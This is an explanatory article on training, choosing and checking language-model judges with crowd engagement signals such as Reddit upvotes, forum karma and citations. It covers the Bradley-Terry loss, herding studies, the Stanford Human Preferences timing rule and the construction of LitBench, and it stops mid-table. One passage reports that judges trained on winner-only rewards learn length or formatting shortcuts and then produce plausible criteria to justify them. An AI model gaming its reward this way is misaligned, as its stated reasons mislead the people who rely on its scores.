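# Using crowd engagement to train or choose language-model judges

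## What does it mean to train or choose a judge by engagement?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or ranks texts. These may be short stories, forum posts or research ideas, but most often they are another language model's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three current uses for such judges: measuring how well a system performs, supplying scores or feedback while another model trains, and labelling or generating data. To decide which judge to trust, users need something to compare its scores with. Upvotes, reactions, comments and citations are plentiful and easy to collect, and researchers have used them in two main ways. They train judges to predict what an audience liked, and they choose, from several models or prompts, the one whose scores best match the audience's response.

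Some tasks don't need this kind of judge, because a program can compare a sum with the known answer or run code against a set of tests. *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls checking against a known answer objective judgment. It distinguishes this from subjective judgment, where no such answer exists and the model has to weigh qualities like usefulness or creativity. Fiction is a clear case of subjective judgment. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench* that two writers given the same prompt can produce different stories that are equally valid. Their benchmark therefore uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them.

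The lack of an answer key matters for training as well as for testing. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming came from rewarding a model whenever a checker confirmed its answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that this method does not carry over easily to tasks where nobody can directly check the quality of an answer, so developers still rely on a learned judge to reward the model on those tasks.

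*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave early support for using language models as judges. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. The experts compared answers because researchers asked them to, so their judgments are a different kind of evidence from engagement.

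### Kinds of judge

A judge can evaluate one text at a time (pointwise), two (pairwise) or a whole list. How the judge was made matters more for what follows, and three kinds recur in the literature.

A zero-shot judge is a general-purpose model used with no training on the task. The user pastes the texts into a prompt, perhaps names some criteria, and asks for a grade or a choice. Fein and colleagues asked each model for a short explanation followed by "A" or "B". They ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt.

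A scalar reward model outputs only a number. To build one, Fein and colleagues took an existing language model and added a small layer that converts its internal representation of a story into a score. They then adjusted all of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training changes, using pairs of stories with a known winner.

A generative judge is a model trained to write its verdict in words. It may write only "A" or "B", or it may first list criteria and compare the texts on each. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives one way to turn the verdict into a numerical score, which is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" where the verdict appears. A judge that gives "A" a 90% probability therefore scores that text higher than a judge that gives it 60%.

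The names overlap in practice. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts the ordinary prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. The difference between prompting and training still matters for engagement, because votes can affect a zero-shot judge only through someone's choice of model and prompt, while training on votes can change the weights of the other two.

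None of the three kinds is clearly the best. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared them in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), using RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Averaged over both tests, the best prompted model scored 79.6%, the best scalar model 80.6% and the team's own generative judge 81.5%. The prompted models date from 2024, so these results provide little evidence of how current ones would rank.

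A generative judge writes out reasons that a person can read and dispute, but those reasons may have little to do with its verdict. The same team took a judge that already wrote out its reasoning and trained it further, with a reward that depended mainly on naming the right winner. The share of correct verdicts rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%, measured against reference evaluations that another model had drawn up from human feedback. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, describe a likely mechanism in which the model learns to rely on length or formatting, because these often predict the label, and then produces a plausible criterion to go with that shortcut. This matters for engagement because a vote count shows only which response won, with no reasons that could correct the judge's own.

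### The Bradley-Terry loss

Scalar reward models usually learn through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each text gets a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then needs a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction was poor. For a pair with a known winner ("chosen") and loser ("rejected"), it is

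loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores the chosen story 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicted a 73% chance that the chosen story would win. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the scores had been reversed, the predicted chance would have been 27% and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69.

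Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all pairs. A pair's push on the scores equals one minus the predicted chance of the actual winner, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore change the model most. The usual test after training is pairwise accuracy. This is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the text that the reference label favours, and random guessing would get 50%.

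Adding 100 to every score would not change the formula's result, so a score of 1.2 means only that a story is rated above one with 0.2, not that it is good. The formula also ignores the margin of victory. A story that beat its rival by 5,000 votes to 20 counts the same as one that won by 25 to 20, unless whoever prepares the data filters or weights the pairs.

Nothing in the formula refers to quality. The people who assemble the pairs decide what "chosen" means, and in LitBench it means the story with more upvotes. The same is true of judges trained by other methods. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge on the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, giving it a reward of 1 when it named the more-cited of two papers and 0 when it did not.

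### Engagement signals

An engagement signal is a record of what an audience did with a text. The common signals differ a good deal in what a person has to do to produce them.

| Signal | What a person does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote or downvote | Clicks an arrow beside a post, with no reason given | A net count, which forums often call karma; some forums give more weight to voters of higher standing |
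| Reaction | Picks an icon from a short menu, such as a heart or a laughing face | A count for each icon |
| Comment | Writes a reply, whether to praise, add, correct or quarrel | A number of comments, and their text |
| Share | Passes the text on to other people, often under their own name | A count of shares or reposts |
| Citation | Lists an earlier work in a new paper, to build on it, credit it or dispute it | A count that can go on growing for years |

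Upvoting takes a second and citing requires writing a paper, but people do both for their own purposes, not because a researcher asked them a question.

The main difference between engagement and labels from hired raters is that the raters are asked a specific question. They get two texts and usually some instructions, and have to answer even when neither text is interesting. *Just Ask the Model* compares GPT-5 Pro with expert evaluators who had rated 60 working papers in economics and social science for The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges reviews of research. The model and the experts used the same rubric, so it is clear what question both were answering. On overall quality, the model's rankings agreed with the experts' at least as well as the experts' agreed with one another.

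Asking raters takes a lot of time, however. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from citation counts. If a rater needed two minutes per pair, judging each pair once would take about 24,000 hours, and most pairs need a rater who knows the field. They also argue that a few raters cannot represent the preferences of a whole community, which citations naturally reflect. That seems right, but what a community prefers can differ from what is good.

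Labels collected by asking raters aren't a gold standard either. Chehbouni and colleagues collect evidence that studies with human raters often leave their criteria undefined, or give instructions so vague that raters understand the task differently from the researchers. One example is SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries. Its makers told raters what "fluency" meant, but of three later papers that tested LLM judges on it, one gave no definition and another made up its own. A researcher who finds such a fault can rewrite the question and ask again, which isn't possible with upvotes because voters weren't asked a question.

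Star ratings fall between the two, because shops ask for them but seldom explain what a star means. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for people who use LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) warn that reviews often mix praise with complaint, so treating the rating as the ground truth for the review adds noise.

### Goodhart's law and three uses of engagement

The target quality is the property a judge should measure, such as sound reasoning or good storytelling. Engagement is a proxy for it, a measurable quantity used in its place. A confound is anything other than the target quality that affects engagement, such as the hour of posting, the length of the text or the author's fame.

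Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A call centre that pays its staff for short calls will get short calls, partly because some of the staff hang up on people with difficult problems. Call length may have been a fair sign of efficiency until pay depended on it. (The law has several variants, which matter once somebody optimises a system against a judge.)

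Engagement can be used to train or choose a judge in three ways. They differ in how strongly they optimize the proxy, and so in how much of this trouble to expect. Fein and colleagues have used all three.

Training a judge's weights on engagement gives engagement the most influence over the judge. LitBench has 43,827 training pairs, and each can shift every weight in the model. Any feature of a story that helps predict votes can affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with storytelling. The effect can also spread to other projects. *EnGRICH* (2026), which concerns generative judges for a range of tasks, includes some of LitBench's pairs in its training mixture, so a judge can pick up a little of Reddit voters' taste even if the people who later use it have never considered Reddit.

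Choosing a model or a prompt by its agreement with engagement does not change the model's weights. For their zero-shot judges, Fein and colleagues wrote six candidate prompts and tried each on 500 pairs from the training set. For each model family, they kept the prompt whose verdicts most often matched the votes. The crowd has much less influence on the judge this way than it does in training. As a rough calculation, picking one prompt out of six can carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information from the crowd into the judge, whereas the training set's labels can carry up to 43,827 bits.

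Even a little information can do harm if the candidates differ in the wrong way. Three of those six prompts asked the model to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and the other three asked about the writing itself. If upvotes decide which prompt is chosen, one of the first three may well win, and the judge would then be instructed to predict popularity. Alejandro Botas, in a write-up with Matt Brooks, similarly compared graders and prompts by their correlation with karma on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he called karma a flawed stand-in for the quality he was after and suggested that philosophers' grades might be a better check.

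Checking a finished judge against engagement does not optimize the judge for that proxy, provided that nobody acts on the result. The tester runs the judge on texts whose votes are known, reports the agreement and changes nothing. LitBench's 2,480 test pairs serve this purpose. *LLJ Cards* also separates choosing a judge from checking it. In its workflow, users first tune the judge by trying out models, prompts and settings, then fix the design, score all the cases and report how well the scores match a reference. In practice, it is easy to slip back into choosing. If a builder sees a disappointing figure, rewrites the prompt and runs the test again, the test pairs are no longer independent of the judge.

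A check is also only as reliable as the measure it uses for comparison. Social scientists speak of convergent validity when a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same thing. That correlation supports the new measure only if the older one has been shown to be valid. Somebody would first have to show that a forum's karma measures sound reasoning before using it this way.

Another kind of pressure begins when a developer trains a model to score well with the finished judge. The judge's agreement on a fixed test is a poor guide to the results of that training. Liu and colleagues trained several judges to imitate a stronger model, which they used as the standard of truth. Some of the judges performed similarly on a fixed test but led to very different results when other models were trained to score well with them.

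## How closely does engagement track quality?

Training a judge on votes, choosing one by votes and checking one against votes all depend on how closely votes follow the target quality. A simple model helps to separate the things that raise or lower a vote count:

K = aQ + bX + e

K is the engagement that a text receives, such as its karma, Q is its target quality, and X is the confounds. The noise term e covers everything else, such as whether one enthusiastic reader was online that day. The weights a and b measure how strongly quality and the confounds affect engagement. To make the weights comparable, we assume that K, Q and X each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

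X combines several influences that would each have their own weight in a fuller model. Exposure is the number of people who see the text. Timing matters because a post that appears on a busy day soon drops down the page. Length can make a text look thorough or put readers off. A topic may interest everyone on a forum or only a few specialists. A famous author has followers who read whatever she publishes, and the title affects how many other people click. These influences can be hard to separate from quality. For example, if long posts get more karma because they contain more evidence, part of the apparent effect of length is an effect of quality.

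### The ceiling on a perfect judge

Suppose for now that Q, X and e are unrelated to one another. On this scale, the correlation between two quantities is the average of their product. To find the correlation between karma and quality, multiply both sides of the equation by Q:

KQ = aQ² + bXQ + eQ

Because Q² averages 1 while XQ and eQ average 0, the correlation between Q and karma is a. A judge that measured quality perfectly would give every text the score Q, so if a is 0.5, its scores would correlate with karma at only 0.5.

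A judge can beat that figure only by picking up the confounds. The table assumes that a is 0.5 and b is 0.6. Its middle column gives the pairwise accuracy for each correlation r, calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This formula holds for randomly drawn pairs when the scores follow a bell curve.

| Judge | Correlation with karma | Pairwise accuracy against votes | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
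| Measures quality perfectly | 0.50 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Measures only the confounds | 0.60 | 70% | 0.00 |
| Predicts karma as well as Q and X allow | 0.78 | 79% | 0.64 |

Ranking these judges by their agreement with votes would put the perfect one last. Real candidates are unlikely to differ so much, but a higher correlation with karma can still come from tracking quality better, tracking the confounds better, or both. We can't tell which from the correlation alone.

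For a judge that is given only the text, length and topic are more dangerous confounds than posting time or audience size. Length and topic are visible in the text, so training on votes can build their influence into the judge's scores. Posting time and the number of people who saw the post aren't in the text, so they mostly just lower the judge's agreement with votes.

Quality and the confounds may also be correlated, for instance because good writers tend to become well known. The perfect judge's correlation with karma is then a + bρ, where ρ is the correlation between Q and X. With a and b as in the table and a ρ of 0.3, it rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Karma is then a better guide to quality, but only while quality and the confounds stay correlated. It would be misleadingly low for an excellent post by an unknown author.

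Collecting more votes reduces the noise but does not reduce bX. If readers generally prefer long posts, ten thousand votes will show that preference more clearly than ten. The noise averages out only if people vote independently, but on most sites they can see the score before they vote.

### Herding

Ordinary voting records can't show how much voters copy one another, because a comment with many early votes may simply be good. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem by running a five-month randomized experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each new comment an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote as soon as it was posted. Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian media review, reports that 4,049 comments got the up-vote and 1,942 the down-vote, so the great majority served as the control group.

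According to MIT News, the next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it if it had received an artificial up-vote, and these comments ended with average scores 25% above those of the control group. Artificial down-votes had no comparable lasting effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), a summary for general readers, Taylor explains that some people added their own down-votes while others corrected the artificial one, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. He and his co-authors also checked whether the artificial votes had merely attracted a different sort of voter. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least a significant part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

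A 25% rise is small compared with the gap between popular and unpopular stories, but it is enough to turn 20 votes into 25, so close pairs are poor evidence of which text readers preferred. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, but those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who had run earlier experiments on social influence, suggested to MIT News that the difference between up-votes and down-votes might reflect a generally positive mood on that site. The 25% figure may therefore not apply to other forums.

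Watts's earlier work shows how far such effects can build up when everyone can see what is popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group chose with no information about other people's choices. The researchers divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where participants could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the differences between worlds showed how much a song's success depended on chance and imitation.

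*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares two experiments in which participants could see which songs were popular. In the first, the songs appeared in random order with their download counts beside them. A participant had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second, the site listed the songs from most to least downloaded, and the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

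Success became more unequal as a result. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when a single song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds with a random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 across those with a ranked list. In the second experiment, the group that chose without seeing download counts had a coefficient of 0.19. Success also varied about 50% more from world to world with the ranked list, although that increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of about 0.06). Most forums resemble the second experiment because they sort posts partly by votes.

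Quality still had some influence. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged a song's success over all eight worlds, the average closely followed its popularity in the independent group. A real forum is only one world, so nobody can average out the effects of chance.

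In the model's terms, herding lets noise affect exposure. A lucky early vote puts a post in front of more people, some of whom also vote for it, so the luck grows instead of averaging out. False popularity figures can do further damage. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up in the same kind of artificial market, distorted figures weakened the correlation between a song's appeal and its success, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

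Wider reading may limit the problem. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, Salganik and Watts found that people who could see the counts listened to 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment, and success seemed to vary less between worlds. They suspect that when people listened to more songs, appealing ones were less likely to go unnoticed. The two audiences also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

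### What people engage with and what they say they want

Voters on a forum choose to express approval, but social media companies also count replies, reposts and time spent looking at a post, all of which people may give to posts they dislike. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this kind of engagement differs from what users say they want.

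The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected for each user, based on predictions of what that person would engage with. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order, without labels, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some took part more than once, giving 1,730 completed surveys. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which reduces the risk that they picked favourable results afterwards.

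The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's selection scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.38 |
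| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | −0.02 |

Selecting for predicted engagement increased the anger in people's feeds far more than it increased the number of tweets they wanted. On political subjects, users preferred the most recent tweets to those the algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues point out that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed in Twitter's own experiments, so the extra engagement was real even though users hardly valued the tweets more.

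A judge trained to predict engagement does much the same job as that algorithm, and it could learn to reward anger in the same way. But the comparison isn't exact, because Twitter's algorithm predicted what one particular user would do, including passive behaviour such as lingering on a tweet for two minutes. An up-vote is more deliberate, so karma may follow people's considered preferences more closely than Twitter's engagement did. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet individually, whereas they would normally have scrolled past many of them.

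People's stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per user by that user's stated preferences, the resulting feed had less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's. But hostility fell mainly because the new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want would therefore remove some of the bias in engagement but leave, or even strengthen, the preference for their own side.

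### Karma and a later vote

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its posts present arguments or research. In the forum's Decade Review, users gave older posts between −9 and +9 points according to how valuable they had turned out to be. One user compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47.

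His analysis, which he described as rough, covered the top 150 posts in the review and the top 371 by karma. More than half of the 150 weren't among the 371, and he assigned each of these a karma rank of 1,000. The correlation depends partly on that arbitrary number, and it provides little evidence about ordinary posts because the comparison left out every post that did not reach the top of the review.

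A more basic problem is that both votes come from the same community. People who valued a post in the review had probably heard of it because it did well at the time, and they may have favoured the same topics and authors in both votes. Suppose the review score follows the same model as karma, with the same confounds and the same weights (a on quality, b on confounds) but separate noise. The correlation between the two is then a² + b². A value of 0.47 could mean that a is 0.69 and confounds have no effect, or equally that a is 0.3 and b is 0.62, in which case the votes agree mainly because they share the same biases. The correlation alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

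An assessment independent of the votes would be more informative, but the available one covers only eight prize-winning posts. Another forum user compared their karma with one researcher's estimates of their value and found a correlation of about 0.4. With so few posts, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance (p of about 0.3).

Posts with high karma also tend to be long. In one count, the forum's posts averaged 1,235 words, while those with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600. Careful arguments take more space, so the difference doesn't necessarily indicate bias. The user who made the count also sampled 20 high-karma posts and guessed that about 30% of high-karma posts had significant problems in their reasoning, with a range of 10% to 50%. His estimate suggests that high karma doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but he didn't examine low-karma posts in the same way, so the estimate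 doesn't show whether posts with more karma are better reasoned.

The effect of topic is easier to see. The ten posts with the most karma in 2022 were all about the EA community, although community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Two of the forum's staff attributed this to the number of people able to take part. Specialists in animal welfare and in pandemics may never vote on each other's technical posts, but both have opinions about the community. Posts with more karma also stay on the front page longer, so an early lead brings in more readers, much as the ranked list did for popular songs.

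### The case for engagement

None of this makes votes worthless, and they have one large advantage over a small panel of raters. Many weak opinions can add up to a strong one. Suppose that each reader's opinion has a correlation of only 0.3 with quality and that readers make their mistakes independently. If r is that correlation, the average opinion of n readers has a correlation with quality of

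r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

This is 0.84 with 25 readers and 0.95 with 100. Few individual experts are likely to do as well on a matter of taste.

The formula also shows how much the argument depends on independence. If every reader weighs a shared bias, such as a liking for long posts, as heavily as quality, the correlation cannot exceed 0.71, however many people vote. A large crowd is therefore most useful when its members have different biases.

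People who engage with a work can also bear the consequences of a bad choice, while a hired rater loses nothing by preferring the worse text. A researcher who builds on an unsound paper may waste a year, and someone who downloads a bad song is left with it in their collection. Hired raters also sometimes misunderstand vague instructions. Readers avoid this problem because they get no instructions, but it is less clear what they were judging.

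The music experiments provide some direct evidence that behaviour can reflect opinion well. Listeners rated each song from one to five stars before deciding whether to download it. Salganik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a song's average rating and the share of its listeners who downloaded it. This figure could be somewhat high, because rating a song just beforehand may have influenced the decision to download it. But it is based on downloads per listener, which largely removes the effect of exposure. On a forum that records how many people read each post, votes per reader should similarly be a better signal than total votes.

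Engagement should track quality best when readers can judge the target quality for themselves and have reason to care about it. Votes should work well for judging whether a story is enjoyable, since readers' enjoyment is a large part of what the judge should measure. They should work much less well for judging whether a statistical argument is correct, because most voters can't check it. In one set of fact-checking contributions, quality and engagement had almost no relationship. Comparisons should also be more reliable when the texts had a similar chance of attracting votes. Two stories written for the same prompt at about the same time are easier to compare than a technical post and a community dispute, and researchers who use Reddit votes try to remove the effects of timing and length for the same reason. The signal should be stronger if people read widely and vote before they can see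 the score. Even then, a large gap in votes is better evidence than a small one, because a single early vote can reverse a close result.

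## How are votes turned into training data, and how good is the judge?

The Bradley-Terry loss needs pairs with a known winner. The obvious way to get them from a forum is to take two replies to the same post and label the one with more votes the winner. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) labelled pairs of Reddit comments this way for a judge's early training. But an earlier comment has usually had more readers, so these labels partly reflect which comment was posted first.

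### The timing rule

Earlier comments have more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues released in 2023, removes this head start by including a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later.

The table uses invented numbers to show why this works. In each row, two people post stories for the same prompt, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The morning story gets 1,000 readers and the afternoon story gets 400.

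| Morning story | Afternoon story | Share of readers who upvoted | Winner by votes alone | Under the timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 votes | 60 votes | 10% and 15% | Morning (wrong) | Pair dropped |
| 100 votes | 20 votes | 10% and 5% | Morning (right) | Pair dropped |
| 100 votes | 120 votes | 10% and 30% | Afternoon (right) | Pair kept, afternoon wins |

Someone who builds a dataset from Reddit can see the votes but not the number of readers. In the first two rows the morning story leads, and the builder can't tell from the votes whether people liked it more or more people saw it. The rule drops both pairs, even though the second row's label would have been correct. In the third row the afternoon story leads despite having fewer readers, so a head start can't explain its lead.

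The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. If a text has n readers and a share s of them upvote it, it gets v = n × s votes, and so

s_later / s_earlier = (v_later / v_earlier) × (n_earlier / n_later)

When the earlier text had at least as many readers as the later one, the last factor is at least 1, so the later text's lead in votes understates how much more its readers liked it. In the third row, the vote ratio is 1.2, but multiplying it by 1,000/400 gives a true ratio of 3.

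The rule can pick the wrong winner when the earlier text has fewer readers. A story posted at 3 a.m. may find a smaller audience than one posted in the evening. Sorting by votes can also create this gap. If a couple of lucky votes lift an afternoon story to the top of the page and 2,000 people read it, approval from only 6% of them gives it 120 votes, which can beat an earlier story that 10% of a smaller audience liked. The Stanford team also point to the herding that Muchnik and colleagues measured, and they warn that a judge trained on SHP may not match the opinions of people who vote without seeing the score.

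SHP has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and law. Its creators chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful answers. They required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and left out comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question. They intended the labels to reflect helpfulness, but note that the preferred answer isn't necessarily more factual, since most commenters cite no sources.

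The team also trained two judges, called SteamSHP, on these pairs and on a set of helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The larger judge matched the label on 72.8% of test pairs and the smaller on 72.0%. Researchers still use both the data and the judges. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes training pairs from SHP and measures the resulting models with the smaller SteamSHP judge. This is somewhat circular because the judge was trained on votes from the same forums, so a model could raise its score either by giving better answers or by matching a quirk of Reddit voters. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and has between one and ten million entries.

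### Building LitBench

Fein and colleagues applied the timing rule to fiction. The r/WritingPrompts forum has more than a million stories, so they could discard most possible pairs and still have enough. An invented prompt with five stories shows how their filters work.

| Story | Posted | Upvotes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 40 | 400 |
| B | 10:00 | 12 | 300 |
| C | 11:00 | 45 | 700 |
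| D | 13:00 | 8 | 500 |
| E | 15:00 | 90 | 650 |

They first filtered individual stories. A story needed at least 10 upvotes, because very small counts are mostly noise, which removes D. It also needed at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or roughly 1,500 words. The four remaining stories form six pairs.

The next filter required a vote gap of at least 25% of the winner's count. C beat A by 45 to 40, a gap of 11%, so the filter removes this pair too. Since the loser must have at least 10 votes, the winner needs at least 14, because 13 to 10 is a gap of only 23%.

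The timing rule then removes the pair of A and B, because A had more votes but also came first. That leaves four pairs, in which E beats A, B and C, and C beats B.

The longer story wins in three of those four pairs, and it won 65.25% of the real pairs that reached this stage. Readers may prefer longer stories. The timing rule may also contribute, because long stories take more time to write and so tend to appear later. To remove the imbalance, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and deleted pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each size of difference. For example, if 60 winners were about 200 words longer than their rivals and only 30 were about 200 words shorter, they would delete 30 of the pairs with longer winners. Balancing the whole set this way removes at least 30% of the pairs.

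After balancing, a judge that always picks the longer story is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Balancing also removes some of the information in the votes, since a story may be longer because its author developed the plot properly. That loss seems acceptable, given how easily a judge can learn to favor longer stories.

The result was a training set of 43,827 pairs, made from 50,309 stories, and a test set of 2,480 pairs, made from 3,543 stories. The training stories all date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 or later. This keeps the two sets apart and made it less likely that the language models of the time had already been trained on the test stories.

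### How much the margin matters

Requiring a minimum percentage gap in votes protects less against chance when the counts are small. If people vote independently, a count of N typically varies by about √N by chance. When a story wins by 14 to 10, its lead is 4 votes, but chance typically shifts that lead by about 4.9. If both stories had the same number of readers, roughly one pair in five with these counts would have the wrong winner. At 100 to 75, also close to the minimum gap, about one pair in thirty would. Many of the losing stories in LitBench have close to 10 votes, so some of its labels are probably wrong for this reason.

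Researchers disagree about how much this harms training. The Stanford team got better results on a cooking forum when they kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and took no more than five pairs from each post. But *WorldPM* (2025) found that the size of the vote difference had no effect on how useful pairs of StackExchange answers were for training. It compared four groups of pairs, with differences ranging from 1–2 votes to 11 or more.

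The two results come from different tests, so they conflict less than they appear to. The Stanford team tested their judge on further votes from the same forum, while *WorldPM* used general benchmarks such as RewardBench. Close pairs might also do little harm in a large training set, because random mistakes shrink the differences between scores without reversing them. Suppose readers would prefer story A to story B 90% of the time, but chance reverses one label in five. The training data would then favour A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of such comparisons. A judge trained on them would underestimate the preference for A but still rank A above B.

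In a test set, the same mistakes lower the judge's measured accuracy. If one label in five is wrong, a perfect judge scores 80%. This is why the Stanford team recommend reporting accuracy separately for narrow and wide margins. LitBench's accuracy figures also aren't comparable with SteamSHP's 72–73%, because SHP's test set includes pairs with much closer scores.

A further option is to keep the close pairs and tell the model how close they were. *VPO* (2024), a method for training text generators on preferences, uses SHP's vote counts to set a target probability for each pair instead of a plain win or loss. The simplest target of this kind would be the winner's share of the votes. A story that won by 5,000 to 20 would get a target of 99.6%, and one that won by 25 to 20 would get 56%. With a target p and a difference d between the two scores, the loss becomes

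loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

This loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, so the model learns to give the two items in the second pair almost equal scores. The same loss would work for a judge, but the judge would also learn any bias in the vote margin. For example, a story that won by a large margin because it was at the top of the page would get a label that is too confident.

### Agreement with votes

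The best scalar judge that Fein and colleagues trained on LitBench picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of test pairs, and their best generative judge did almost as well. The best zero-shot judge they tried, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 73%. With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error on each figure is a little under two points, or slightly more because some stories appear in several pairs, so the five-point gap is probably real.

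The trained judge was also far cheaper to run. It had 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and Fein and colleagues could train a model of that size in at most about a day on eight graphics processors. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in March 2026, has the same headline accuracy figures as the 2025 preprint.

But the 78% measures agreement with votes, which can differ from quality. In the previous section's worked example, a judge that reached 79% by learning both quality and confounds had a correlation of only 0.64 with quality. LitBench's filters make such a result less likely by reducing the influence of length and posting time, and pairing stories from the same prompt removes much of the influence of topic. Neither step removes the influence of herding, the author's reputation or voters' tastes. The preprint cites reports that Reddit's users are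 disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and acknowledges that the benchmark reflects these groups' preferences.

To find out which qualities win votes, Fein and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's numerical representation of a text into features that people can try to interpret. They limited it to 32 features and trained a simple model to predict the winning story in each pair from them. The model was right on 61.2% of pairs it had not been trained on. Winning stories tended to have more of the protagonist's inner thoughts, more jokes about storytelling itself and more witty or dark dialogue. Losing stories had more long explanations of an invented world. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and found a similar pattern, with winners often relying on a twist or a clever punchline.

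They conclude that the labels capture aspects of writing quality and not just "metadata-like popularity artifacts". The evidence for the second half of that claim is weak. The features came from the text of the stories, so they could hardly have included posting time or the author's fame. The largest weight in their published selection was a negative one for first-person narration that stays close to the narrator's point of view. Plenty of excellent fiction is written that way, so the weight seems to reflect the forum's preference more than bad writing. A model with 61.2% accuracy also leaves most of the trained judge's advantage over guessing unexplained.

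### What the filters contribute

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training the same 1-billion-parameter model on less carefully filtered versions of the data and evaluating each resulting model on the LitBench test set.

| Training pairs | Filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
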